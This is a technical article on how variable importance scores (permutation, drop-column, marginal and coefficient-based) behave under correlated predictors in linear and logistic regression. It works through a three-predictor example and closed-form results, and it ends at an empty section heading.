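# Variable importance under correlated predictors and nonlinear responses in regression and logistic models

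## What a variable importance score measures

Variable importance scores rank the inputs of a predictive model, called predictors, by how much they matter. The quantity the model predicts is called the response. According to Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, ecologists, management scholars and market researchers compute these scores, usually to learn which of many measured variables is most closely related to an outcome.

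Different importance scores often disagree on the same data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 predictors. The forest predicted well, and they ranked its predictors in two standard ways, once by shuffling each predictor's values and once by removing each predictor and retraining the forest. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were in the top six both times, but in a different order.

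Two importance scores can even rank the same predictors in opposite orders. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes a linear model in which one predictor has a coefficient of 1 and another a coefficient of 0.5. The first predictor ranks higher by coefficient, but a Shapley score, which divides credit among correlated predictors, reverses the order for some values of the remaining coefficient and the correlation. Both scores are correct, but they measure different quantities, which coincide only under conditions that real data seldom meet.

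### Regression vocabulary

Linear regression predicts the response as a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors. Least squares chooses these weights, called coefficients, to minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. A coefficient gives the expected change in the response when its predictor rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. As scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* points out, this differs from the slope of a line through a plot of the response against one predictor, because in the plot the other predictors vary too.

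Logistic regression models a yes-or-no response by passing the weighted sum of the predictors through an S-shaped curve that turns it into a probability. Its coefficients are those that minimise log loss rather than squared error. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of what actually happened gets smaller.

Raw coefficients make poor importance scores because they depend on units. Height in metres gets a coefficient 100 times as large as the same height in centimetres. The standardised coefficient removes the units by multiplying the raw coefficient by the predictor's standard deviation and dividing by the response's. The t-statistic instead divides the raw coefficient by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error from estimating it with only a sample. A large t-statistic can therefore reflect a strong effect or just a lot of data.

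Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual response. R-squared compares that error with the variance of the response to give the share of variance the model explains. Both look too good on the data used to fit the model, so careful analysts compute them on data held out from fitting. Any score from a finite sample also only estimates its population value, which is the value it would converge to with unlimited data.

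Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Collinearity means that some predictors predict another one well. Course notes from Stanford show the extreme case, a model that contains the same predictor twice. Adding 100 to one copy's coefficient and subtracting 100 from the other's leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot determine either coefficient.

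The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures milder cases. A predictor's VIF is 1/(1 − R-squared), where the R-squared comes from regressing that predictor on all the others. Correlation with the other predictors multiplies the variance of the predictor's estimated coefficient by this factor. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, each explains 0.81 of the other's variance, so each has a VIF of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3, and its coefficient's standard error is 2.3 times as large as it would be without the correlation. The remaining 0.19 is the variance of the predictor's unique part, which is the residual from regressing it on the other predictors.

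Penn State's *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors* uses blood pressure data on 20 people. Weight and body surface area correlate at 0.875, and the other five predictors together explain 88% of the variance in weight, which gives weight a VIF of 8.42. The course's rule of thumb is that a VIF above 4 warrants a closer look and one above 10 is a cause for concern. Pairwise correlations can miss collinearity, since a predictor may be nearly a sum of two others without correlating strongly with either. Collinearity need not hurt prediction. Removing body surface area and pulse lowered the R-squared (adjusted for the number of predictors) only from 99.44% to 98.97%.

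### Three questions behind one word

Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor who predicts a disease from several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are individually associated with the disease, or whether the best prediction requires measuring a particular biomarker. Someone auditing the doctor's model wants to know which biomarkers the model uses.

Marginal association is the strength of the relation between a predictor and the response when all other predictors are ignored. A well-known teaching dataset records sales of a product in 200 markets, along with advertising budgets for television, radio and newspapers. In course notes from Portland State University, newspaper spending has a modest correlation of 0.23 with sales.

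Newspaper spending is not needed to predict sales in an example from slides by CISPA, a German research centre. The model's R-squared is 0.8972 with all three media and 0.89719 without newspapers. Newspaper spending correlates with radio spending at 0.35, and radio spending correlates with sales at 0.58, so adding newspaper spending to a model that already includes radio barely improves its predictions. A predictor that adds nothing once the others are known is called a null predictor, however strong its marginal association with the response.

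A score can also measure reliance, which is whether a particular fitted model's predictions depend on the predictor. A model can rely on a predictor that is useless for predicting the response. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two nearly identical predictors had no connection with the response, yet the fitted regression contained 0.36 times one minus 0.36 times the other. The two terms cancel as long as the predictors move together, so shuffling one of them makes the predictions worse. The model therefore relies on both predictors, although neither has any marginal association with the response or is needed to predict it.

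A predictor can also be necessary despite having no marginal association with the response. For example, if the response is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 when they match, the two tosses together determine the response, but knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, distinguish reliance from need using ordinary regression output. Coefficients measure reliance, or how sensitive the predictions are to a predictor, while t-statistics measure need, or how hard the predictor is to replace. People have long interpreted both as "importance".

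Researchers disagree about whether redundancy should lower a predictor's score. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call the lowering "correlation distortion". They grant that a score of zero is technically correct for a predictor that another one duplicates, but expect users to conclude, wrongly, that the response does not depend on it. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, reply that it depends on the purpose. For example, floor area and number of rooms overlap as predictors of a house's price. This overlap should lower both scores if the user wants to know what each predictor contributes uniquely, but not if the user just wants useful predictors. Their reply seems right, and it makes "distortion" a poor name, because the lowered score is often a correct measure of something the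 user did not intend to measure.

### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Reliance is a property of one fitted model, while the population versions of marginal association and need are properties of the process that produced the data. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) links facts about the model to an engineer who monitors and debugs it, and facts about the process to a scientist who wants to learn about the world.

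The engineer wants the score to reveal a model's dependence on a useless predictor, while the scientist considers that dependence noise. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives an example from biology, where researchers look for the genes behind an outcome with the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The biologists do not care about that particular model, since many others might represent the same process equally well. A score that spread credit over correlated genes identified more of the genes behind the outcome than a score that followed the lasso's coefficients.

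Software tends to report how much a particular model relies on a predictor. According to scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, permutation importance "does not reflect the intrinsic predictive value of a feature by itself". A predictor with a low score in a bad model could have a high one in a good model, so the page recommends checking the model on held-out data before looking at any importances.

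*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) splits the gap between an estimated score and its population target into two parts. The first comes from the difference between the fitted model and the best possible predictor, for instance when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. The second comes from evaluating the fitted model on finite data, and is the only part that more evaluation data reduces.

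Causal importance concerns how the response would change if someone intervened to change the predictor, and even a good predictor may have no such effect. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) treat statistical, predictive, functional and causal relevance as different notions, each with its own definition of an unimportant predictor. They write that the question of which predictors matter "has no single answer". Nobody in this literature seems to dispute this, even those who argue over which definition should be the default.

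### The main families of score

Most of the scores in use belong to one of these families:

- Coefficient scores rank predictors by the size of the standardised coefficient or the t-statistic.
- Marginal scores, such as the squared correlation with the response, look at one predictor at a time.
- Permutation importance is the rise in a fitted model's error when an analyst shuffles one predictor's values and does not refit the model.
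- Conditional permutation importance restricts the shuffling so that the new values stay plausible given the other predictors.
- Drop-column importance, which many papers call LOCO (leave one covariate out), is the rise in error when an analyst removes one predictor and refits the model.
- The Shapley share, known as LMG in the regression literature, is a predictor's average gain in explained variance over all orders of entering the predictors.
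- Impurity importance, which exists only for models built from decision trees, adds up the improvement in fit from every split on a predictor.

Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which people from industry and science mostly chose importance measures by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed.

### When the scores agree

Suppose the response is a weighted sum of uncorrelated predictors plus noise, and every predictor has mean 0 and variance 1. A predictor with coefficient b then has covariance b with the response, because the other terms contribute nothing to the covariance, and by itself it explains b² of the response's variance.

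The predictor also explains b² when it enters after any of the others, since they carry no information about it. Removing it therefore reduces the explained variance by b². Its gain is the same in every order of entry, so the average over all orders is also b². Shuffling its values raises the error of the correct model by a fixed multiple of b². In a large sample, the coefficients all have the same standard error, so the t-statistics also increase in magnitude with the size of b. All of these measures therefore rank the predictors in the same order.

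Grömping notes that when the predictors in a linear regression are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the response add up to R-squared. So do the squared standardised coefficients, and so do the losses in R-squared from removing each predictor in turn. Each predictor then accounts for a distinct share of the explained variance, which may be why people assume the same for data where it isn't true.

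The agreement breaks easily. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen note that interactions can change the rankings even when the predictors are independent. Zero correlation also does not guarantee agreement for a flexible model, meaning one that can fit curves and interactions without their form being specified in advance. A predictor distributed symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its own square, yet a flexible model can compute the square from it exactly. When predictors are correlated, each one's covariance with the response is its own coefficient plus the sum of every other predictor's coefficient times the correlation between the two.

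### The three-predictor example

A small example makes the consequences easy to compute by hand:

y = 2x1 + 0x2 + 1x3 + noise

All three predictors have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9, and x3 is independent of both. The noise has variance 1 and is independent of the predictors. Since x2 has a coefficient of zero, the explained variance is 2² + 1² = 5. The total variance of y is 6, so the best possible R-squared is 5/6, or 0.83. The VIF is 5.3 for x1 and x2, and 1 for x3.

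The covariance with y is 2 for x1, 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for x2, and 1 for x3. The covariance for x2 comes entirely from its correlation with x1. Squaring each covariance gives the variance that the predictor explains when it is the only one in the model.

| Population value | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal association (squared covariance with y) | 4 | 3.24 | 1 |
| The same as a share of y's variance | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

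Marginal association ranks x2 a close second, with more than three times the score of x3, even though x2 is a null predictor and x3 carries information that nothing else in the model can supply. The squared covariances add up to 8.24, well over the 5 units of variance to be explained, because the scores for x1 and x2 count largely the same information twice.

The score of 3.24 is still correct. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend marginal importance for screening and for finding substitutes when some predictors are unavailable. If x1 were expensive to measure and x2 cheap, a model with x2 alone would still explain 54% of the variance in y, and adding x3 would raise that to 71%.

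## Permutation importance in a linear model

Shuffling a predictor's values to compute its permutation importance preserves the predictor's distribution but breaks its relation to the response. Shuffling also breaks the predictor's relation to the other predictors, which critics object to. In a linear regression fitted by least squares, however, the population value of the importance depends only on the predictor's coefficient and variance. Correlation between predictors affects this value only if it changes the coefficient.

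### The procedure

Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree learns from a random sample of the observations, and Breiman tested it on the rest. He shuffled one predictor's values among these test observations and recorded the tree's predictions. He then combined the trees' votes and reported the percentage increase in the misclassification rate.

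In one of his examples, a random forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest that used only that issue had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

Another of Breiman's examples, on diabetes, shows that a forest can rely on a predictor that adds little accuracy. Predictor 2 had the highest importance, followed by predictors 8 and 6. A forest with predictor 2 alone had an error rate of 29.7%. Adding predictor 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, while adding predictor 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to predictor 8 carrying some of the same information as predictor 2. The forest used both, so shuffling either one increased its error.

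Current software applies the same idea to any fitted model. The procedure in scikit-learn's documentation is:

1. Compute the model's score, such as R-squared, on a dataset.
2. Shuffle one predictor's column and compute the score again with the same model.
3. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the resulting scores.
4. Subtract this average from the original score to get the predictor's importance.
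5. Restore the column and move on to the next predictor.

The documentation's example predicts the progression of diabetes and shuffles each predictor 30 times. The model's R-squared on held-out data is 0.356. The importances are 0.204 for a blood measurement, 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex. These four add up to 0.524, more than the model's R-squared, so they cannot be shares of the explained variance.

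Each random shuffle gives a slightly different importance estimate. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, remove this variation by pairing every observation's value of the predictor with every other observation's remaining data. They also divide the error after shuffling by the original error instead of subtracting, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means the error doubles. Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, uses a single fixed shuffle that moves every value half the dataset away in rank order.

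Researchers disagree about whether to compute permutation importance on held-out data. According to scikit-learn, held-out data show which predictors help the model generalise. Dorador argues that training data are enough, because a model can rely on a predictor whether or not it overfits. The choice matters for a predictor that is noise and independent of the others. Least squares usually gives such a predictor a small nonzero coefficient because of a chance relation in the training data, so its score averaged over all shuffles is positive on those data. On new data its score is zero on average, because shuffling only replaces one set of useless values with another.

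### The population value

A linear model's prediction is b_j·x_j + r, where b_j is the coefficient of predictor x_j and r is the rest of the prediction. The mean squared error is the average of (y − r − b_j·x_j)². Shuffling x_j preserves its mean and variance but makes it independent of both y and r.

Expanding the square gives three terms. The average of (y − r)² does not involve x_j, and the average of b_j²·x_j² is the same before and after shuffling, so both cancel when the old error is subtracted from the new one. Only the cross term changes. Before shuffling it is −2b_j times the average of (y − r)·x_j, and afterwards it is −2b_j times the product of the two separate averages. The difference between them is a covariance:

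permutation importance = 2b_j[Cov(y, x_j) − Cov(r, x_j)]

Fisher and colleagues proved this for any linear model under squared error, whatever method produced its coefficients. The score can be negative if a predictor's coefficient has the wrong sign, because shuffling then removes a harmful term.

Least squares simplifies the formula. Its residuals are uncorrelated with every predictor, since otherwise a change in some coefficient would reduce the error further. This means that Cov(y − r − b_j·x_j, x_j) = 0, or equivalently that Cov(y, x_j) − Cov(r, x_j) = b_j·Var(x_j). Substituting this into the formula gives:

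permutation importance = 2b_j²·Var(x_j)

The formula does not include the correlations between predictors. The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two independent draws of a predictor has twice the variance of one draw. Replacing every value with the predictor's mean would raise the error by only b_j²·Var(x_j).

The result does not require the true relationship to be linear. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, state an exact version for the training data, in which the sum of squared deviations of x_j from its mean replaces the variance. The score equals 2·Var(y) times the squared standardised coefficient. Shuffling therefore ranks the predictors in a least-squares model in the same order as these squared coefficients, so an analyst who has the coefficients does not need to shuffle.

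In the three-predictor example, every variance is 1 and the coefficients are 2, 0 and 1:

| Population value | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal association | 4 | 3.24 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The null predictor x2 falls from second place to last. Shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error from 1 to 9, which is more than the error of 6 from always predicting the mean of y. The error is higher with shuffling because the model still multiplies x1 by 2, even though the values now come from other observations.

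The cancellation is easier to see if x2 has a coefficient of 1 instead of 0. Its covariance with y is then 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, of which 1.8 comes from its correlation with x1. The covariance of x2 with the rest of the prediction is also 1.8. The difference is 1, so x2 scores 2, the same as the independent predictor x3.

Hooker and Mentch checked this in a simulation with ten predictors and 2,000 observations. They compared data with independent predictors to data in which the first two predictors had a correlation of 0.9. Linear models ranked the predictors correctly in both cases, but random forests and neural networks did so only when the predictors were independent.

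### Why correlation sometimes lowers the score

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) seem to contradict this result in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. They derive the same formula, 2b_j²·Var(x_j), but conclude that permutation importance is "strongly sensitive to the correlation between the predictors".

The two conclusions come from varying the correlation while holding different quantities fixed. The three-predictor example fixes the coefficients, whereas Gregorutti and colleagues fix each predictor's covariance with the response, so their coefficients have to change with the correlation.

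Their main case has p predictors with variance 1. Each pair has correlation c, and each predictor has the same covariance t with the response. By symmetry, all the coefficients equal some number b. The covariance of a predictor with the response is its own coefficient plus c times each of the other p − 1 coefficients, so t = b + (p − 1)cb. Solving for b gives:

b = t / (1 − c + pc)

permutation importance = 2[t / (1 − c + pc)]²

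The table shows the importance of each of two predictors under both assumptions, starting from coefficients of 0.7:

| Correlation between the two predictors | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients fixed at 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Covariances with y fixed at 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The decline is steeper with more predictors. Ten predictors with a correlation of 0.5 and the same covariance of 0.7 each have an importance of 0.03. Gregorutti and colleagues also simulated such data and fitted forests of 1,000 trees to it, and the average importance scores followed the curves from the formula.

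The relevant comparison depends on what varies. If the same process generates the response in two populations but the predictors are more correlated in one, the coefficients stay the same and so do the scores. Fixed covariances better describe two questionnaires that measure the same trait equally well. Both have the same relation to the response, and the closer they are to being duplicates, the more the regression splits one effect between them.

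In a least-squares model, the score is low because the shuffled predictor's coefficient was already small before the shuffle. Gregorutti and colleagues and the scikit-learn documentation give the usual explanation for the decline, which is that the model can still get the shuffled information from the correlated predictor. That explanation is misleading here because the model is not refitted after the shuffle, so the other predictor's coefficient cannot increase to compensate.

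Splitting an effect between correlated predictors can rank them below weaker ones. In an example by Gregorutti and colleagues, two predictors each have a covariance of 0.7 with the response and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Four independent predictors each have a covariance of 0.6 with the response. The formula gives 0.27 to each of the correlated pair and 0.72 to each of the others. If an analyst removes one of the pair and refits the model, the score of the remaining one rises to 0.98, the highest in the model. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the scores after each removal when selecting predictors.

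Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If two predictors each have a covariance of 0.3 with the response, each scores 0.18 when they are uncorrelated and 0.72 when their correlation is −0.5. Each predictor partly offsets the other's effect, so the coefficients must be larger to produce the same covariances.

### Duplicates and ridge regression

The process that generates the response does not always determine the fitted coefficients. Suppose y = 2x1 exactly, where x1 has variance 1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 then give perfect predictions, but coefficients of 2 and 0 produce permutation importance scores of 8 and 0, while 102 and −100 produce scores of 20,808 and 20,000.

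Ridge regression picks one of these solutions by minimising the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For coefficients with a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when they are equal, so a very light penalty gives coefficients of almost exactly 1 and 1. The covariance of y with x1 is 2, and the covariance of the rest of the prediction with x1 is 1, so x1 scores 2 × 1 × (2 − 1) = 2, as does its copy. In a model fitted to x1 alone, x1 would score 8.

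Adding a copy cuts the score to a quarter, because the coefficient halves and the score is proportional to its square. With m identical copies, each scores 8/m² and together they score 8/m. The total shrinks as m grows, so adding up the scores of duplicates does not recover the importance of what they measure.

Ridge regression also changes the scores when the predictors are not exact copies. Its residuals are no longer uncorrelated with the predictors. If the penalty is k times the sum of the squared coefficients, added to the mean squared error, the residual's covariance with x_j is k·b_j, and the importance becomes 2b_j²·(Var(x_j) + k). For the three-predictor example with k = 0.1, the results are:

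| Ridge regression, k = 0.1 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Permutation importance | 4.63 | 0.45 | 1.82 |

The penalty moves part of x1's coefficient to x2, which now has a positive score despite being a null predictor. If x2 were not in the dataset, the same penalty would lower the score of x1 only from 8 to 7.27. Most of the drop to 4.63 is therefore due to the correlation. This matters in practice because many analysts use penalised regression when their predictors are correlated. Scikit-learn's own example uses ridge regression, though with a light penalty.

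Sampling error can also make a fitted model rely on useless predictors, as it did with Ewald and colleagues' two nearly identical predictors, whose coefficients were 0.36 and −0.36. If each has variance 1, the covariance formula gives each a score of about 0.26 on new data. Ewald and colleagues treat this as a fault of permutation importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute it to how the model was estimated, since the population score is zero and least squares cannot reliably estimate the coefficients of nearly identical predictors. In their view, the score accurately describes a fitted model that is a poor guide to the population.

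### Whether ignoring correlation is a fault

Critics make two objections to permutation importance. One is that shuffling creates impossible observations. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) calls methods based on unrestricted shuffling "flawed due to extrapolation errors". Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both this paper and the one with the covariance formula.

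This objection is weak against a least-squares model whose coefficients are well estimated. A linear model applies the same coefficients everywhere, whereas flexible models can predict erratically where they had no training data. Hooker and Mentch themselves say that permutation importance misleads only when a flexible model is combined with correlated predictors.

The other objection applies to linear models too. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes several requirements for importance scores and finds that permutation importance violates one of them, because a predictor's score need not shrink towards zero as its correlation with another predictor approaches 1, even though the model could then do without it.

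Dorador considers this criticism "undeserved". He argues that permutation importance measures how much one particular fitted model relies on a predictor. For him, it doesn't matter whether a different model could replace that predictor, so ignoring correlation is "not a bug, but a feature". This is the right measure when, for example, a sensor breaks. If the values of x1 become random after the model is in use, the model's error rises by 8, however well a refitted model could have predicted from x2.

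*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* also supports a score proportional to the squared coefficient for linear models, but it rejects shuffling as a way to compute importance for flexible models. It argues for the squared-coefficient score on the grounds that correlations can change. Suppose two predictors have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation. Their effects nearly cancel in the training data, so a score that divides up the variance of the predictions is near zero for both. But if someone later changes one predictor independently of the other, the prediction will change by that predictor's full coefficient per unit.

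Dorador's case depends more on this choice of question than on his experiments. His 192 simulated scenarios use correlations of at most 0.3, and he says that testing stronger ones "does not appear necessary". The scenarios also take the true importances from linear and logistic models, so they test how well a score recovers what the fitted model does, but not whether a user should want to know that. For least squares, the formula already guarantees close agreement with the coefficients.

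Dorador also accepts that direct importance is not enough for some audits, and proposes a second score, systemic importance. Computing it involves shuffling one predictor and moving the others in proportion to their correlation with it. For a linear model with standardised predictors, the mean squared change in the prediction is then twice the marginal association. In the three-predictor example this gives 8, 6.48 and 2, so x2 ranks second again.

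He applied both scores to a linear regression that predicts the debt-to-income ratio of 2,380 mortgage applicants in Boston. Whether an applicant was Black had a direct importance of 0.03% of the total and a systemic importance of 1.46%. In a model that excluded race, its direct importance was zero, but its systemic importance was 1.11% because other predictors correlate with race. The gap depends heavily on the error measure. In the first model, systemic importance was more than 40 times direct importance with squared changes in the prediction, but about 5 times with absolute changes (4.80% and 0.92%).

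## Dropping a predictor and refitting

Unlike permutation importance, drop-column importance involves refitting the model. The refitted model can still use any information that the other predictors share with the dropped one, so the score measures only the information that the others lack. In the three-predictor example, x3 therefore ranks above x1, although the coefficient of x3 is half as large.

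### The procedure

The idea comes from classical regression. *Measuring the Importance of Variables in Multiple Regression (3 of 3)*, an online statistics lesson, uses the older name "usefulness" for what a predictor adds to a regression that already contains the others. In its example, letters of recommendation correlate at 0.35 with college grades but add practically nothing to a prediction that already uses high school grades and SAT scores. The name LOCO comes from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), which extends the idea to any prediction method.

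Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, fit a random forest and score it on observations not used to train its trees. Then they delete one column, fit a new forest and subtract the new score from the old one. They use the same random seed for both forests so that any change in score comes mainly from the missing predictor. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, recommend several refits instead when the fitting involves randomness.

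The score can also be noisy because an analyst can delete a column only once, whereas shuffling it can be repeated many times and the results averaged. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann therefore splits the data into training and test sets ten times and averages over the splits.

Refitting takes time. On data about New York apartment rents, Parr and colleagues needed 20 seconds for drop-column importance and about one second for permutation importance. The difference matters more for models that take days to train. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes a way to avoid refitting by averaging many small models, each trained on a random subset of the observations and predictors. Averaging only the small models that excluded a predictor gives a model without it, with almost no extra computation.

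Analysts also have to decide whether to retune the model each time they drop a predictor. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the settings once, with all predictors present, and reused them for every refit. They warn that settings chosen for the full model may not suit a smaller one, in which case part of the rise in error comes from poor tuning.

### The linear form

In a linear regression, the score has a simple formula. Regressing x_j on the other predictors splits it into the part they predict and a unique part, u_j. The term b_j·x_j in the full model is therefore the sum of b_j times the predicted part and b_j·u_j.

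When x_j leaves the model, the other predictors can reproduce the predictable part exactly, because it is a weighted sum of them. They cannot reproduce any of b_j·u_j, because u_j is uncorrelated with all of them. The refitted model therefore makes the old error plus b_j·u_j. These two are also uncorrelated, so their variances add:

drop-column importance = b_j²·Var(u_j)

The variance of the unique part is Var(x_j) divided by the VIF. Since permutation importance is 2b_j²·Var(x_j), drop-column importance equals permutation importance divided by twice the VIF. Correlation does not affect permutation importance if the coefficients stay fixed, but it always lowers drop-column importance.

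Verdinelli and Wasserman also express the score as the loss of R-squared times Var(y). Textbooks call the loss of R-squared the squared semipartial correlation.

In the three-predictor example, the unique part of x1 has variance 0.19, so x1 scores 4 × 0.19 = 0.76. The predictor x3 is uncorrelated with the others, so it scores the full 1² × 1 = 1.

| Population value | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
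| Marginal association | 4 | 3.24 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Drop-column importance | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
| R-squared after removal (0.83 before) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Refitting by hand gives the same answer. Without x1, the coefficient of x2 rises from 0 to 1.8, because x2 predicts x1 with a slope of 0.9 and x1 had a coefficient of 2. The refitted model explains 3.24 + 1 = 4.24 of the 5 units that the full model explained, a loss of 0.76.

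Although x1's coefficient is always 2, its rank relative to x3 depends on how strongly x1 and x2 are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, x1 scores 3 and ranks first. At 0.87 it ties with x3, and at 0.99 it scores only 0.08.

The three scores add up to 1.76, far less than the 5 units of explained variance. The remaining 3.24 is variance that either x1 or x2 can explain. When one of them is dropped, the other still explains it, so neither score includes it.

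These calculations hold the coefficients fixed. If the covariances with the response are fixed instead, negative correlation between the predictors can raise the score. In the earlier example with covariances of 0.3, each predictor scores 0.09 when the two are uncorrelated. At a correlation of −0.5, both coefficients double to 0.6 and each predictor scores 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27, which is three times what it explains alone.

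### The link to the t-statistic

The standard error in a t-statistic depends on the predictor's unique part. With n observations, the squared standard error is approximately the noise variance divided by n·Var(u_j). Dividing b_j² by this gives:

t² ≈ n × drop-column importance / noise variance

The sample size and noise variance are the same for every predictor in a model, so ranking predictors by the absolute value of their t-statistics gives the same order as ranking them by drop-column importance. The agreement is exact when scores are computed on the training data. Anyone with ordinary regression output can therefore get this ranking without refitting.

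In the three-predictor example, where the noise variance is 1, more data increases the t-statistics but not the drop-column scores. With 100 observations, the t-statistic is typically around 8.7 for x1 and 10 for x3. With 10,000 observations, it is around 87 and 100. The drop-column scores are 0.76 and 1 at both sample sizes, and the extra data only makes their estimates more precise.

This difference matters most for weak predictors. An independent predictor with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.05 has a drop-column importance of 0.0025, so removing it hardly changes the error. Its t-statistic is around 0.5 with 100 observations, well short of the usual significance cutoff of about 2, but around 50 with a million observations. The t-statistic shows how sure the analyst can be that the predictor adds something, while drop-column importance shows how much it adds.

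### Closed forms for equally correlated predictors

Bladen and colleagues worked out both scores for a design in which all predictors are equally correlated. They start with p independent variables, each with variance 1. Each predictor is one of these variables plus Δ times the sum of all the others, where Δ is a number from 0 up to 1. Every predictor then has the same variance v, and every pair has the same covariance a:

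v = 1 + (p − 1)Δ²

a = 2Δ + (p − 2)Δ²

Δ is a mixing weight, not a correlation. With three predictors and Δ = 0.5, each predictor has variance 1.5 and each pair has covariance 1.25, so the correlation is 0.83.

They take the square root of each score, which puts it on the same scale as the coefficients. For a predictor with coefficient b, their results are:

√(permutation importance) = b·√(2v)

√(drop-column importance) = b(1 − Δ)·√(1 + c)

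They call c the coefficient of absorption. When a predictor with coefficient b leaves the model, each remaining coefficient grows by c·b. Since c is never more than 1/(p − 1), the factor √(1 + c) is close to 1 when there are many predictors. Drop-column importance on the square-root scale is then close to b(1 − Δ), so it falls almost linearly as Δ rises.

Bladen and colleagues did not derive c from the design. They assumed that the drop-column score is proportional to the t-statistic, solved for the value of c that makes this true, and stated the result as a conjecture:

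c = [2Δ + (p − 2)Δ²] / [1 − 4Δ + 2pΔ + p²Δ² − 3pΔ² + 3Δ²]

They then supported the conjecture with simulations, in which the measured values of c showed no visible bias around the formula. But their proof of the link between the two measures depends on the conjecture, so the argument is circular unless c is derived separately.

The omitted-variable formula, a standard result in regression, gives a coefficient of absorption. Suppose a regression of x_i on the remaining predictors gives x_k the slope g_k. Replacing x_i in the equation for y with its prediction from that regression changes the coefficient of x_k from b_k to b_k + b_i·g_k. x_k therefore absorbs b_i·g_k, and the coefficient of absorption is g_k.

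All predictors play the same role in this design, so the p − 1 slopes are equal, and c can stand for each of them. The residual of that regression is uncorrelated with x_k. The covariance of x_i with x_k, which is a, must therefore equal c times the covariance of x_k with the sum of the remaining predictors. That sum includes x_k itself, which contributes v, and p − 2 others, which contribute a each:

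a = c[v + (p − 2)a]

c = a / [v + (p − 2)a]

Substituting the expressions for v and a gives exactly the conjectured formula, so the conjecture is true for population values. The first form of the result is more general because it applies to any set of predictors with equal variances and equal covariances.

The drop-column formula follows too. The variance of the unique part is v − (p − 1)c·a, which simplifies to (1 − Δ)²(1 + c). Multiplying by b² and taking the square root gives the expression of Bladen and colleagues, so their closed form is a special case of b_j²·Var(u_j). The table shows the scores without square roots for three predictors with coefficients of 1:

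| Mixing weight Δ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between each pair | 0 | 0.83 | 0.996 |
| Absorption coefficient c | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 3 | 5.24 |
| Drop-column importance | 1 | 0.36 | 0.015 |

Permutation importance rises here only because mixing increases the variance of the predictors. If the predictors were standardised to variance 1 and kept coefficients of 1, the importance would stay at 2. The absorption coefficient approaches 1/2 because, when all three predictors are nearly identical, dropping one and refitting raises each of the other two coefficients by about half of the dropped coefficient.

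Bladen and colleagues simulated data with 3 to 12 predictors, 20 to 2,000 observations and ten values of Δ, repeating each combination 100 times. The linear regression results closely matched both closed-form expressions, apart from a correctable bias in small samples.

An equal change in the remaining coefficients depends on the symmetry of the design. In the three-predictor example, dropping x1 adds 0.9 times its coefficient to the coefficient of x2 and leaves the coefficient of x3 unchanged.

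### Simulations with four correlated predictors

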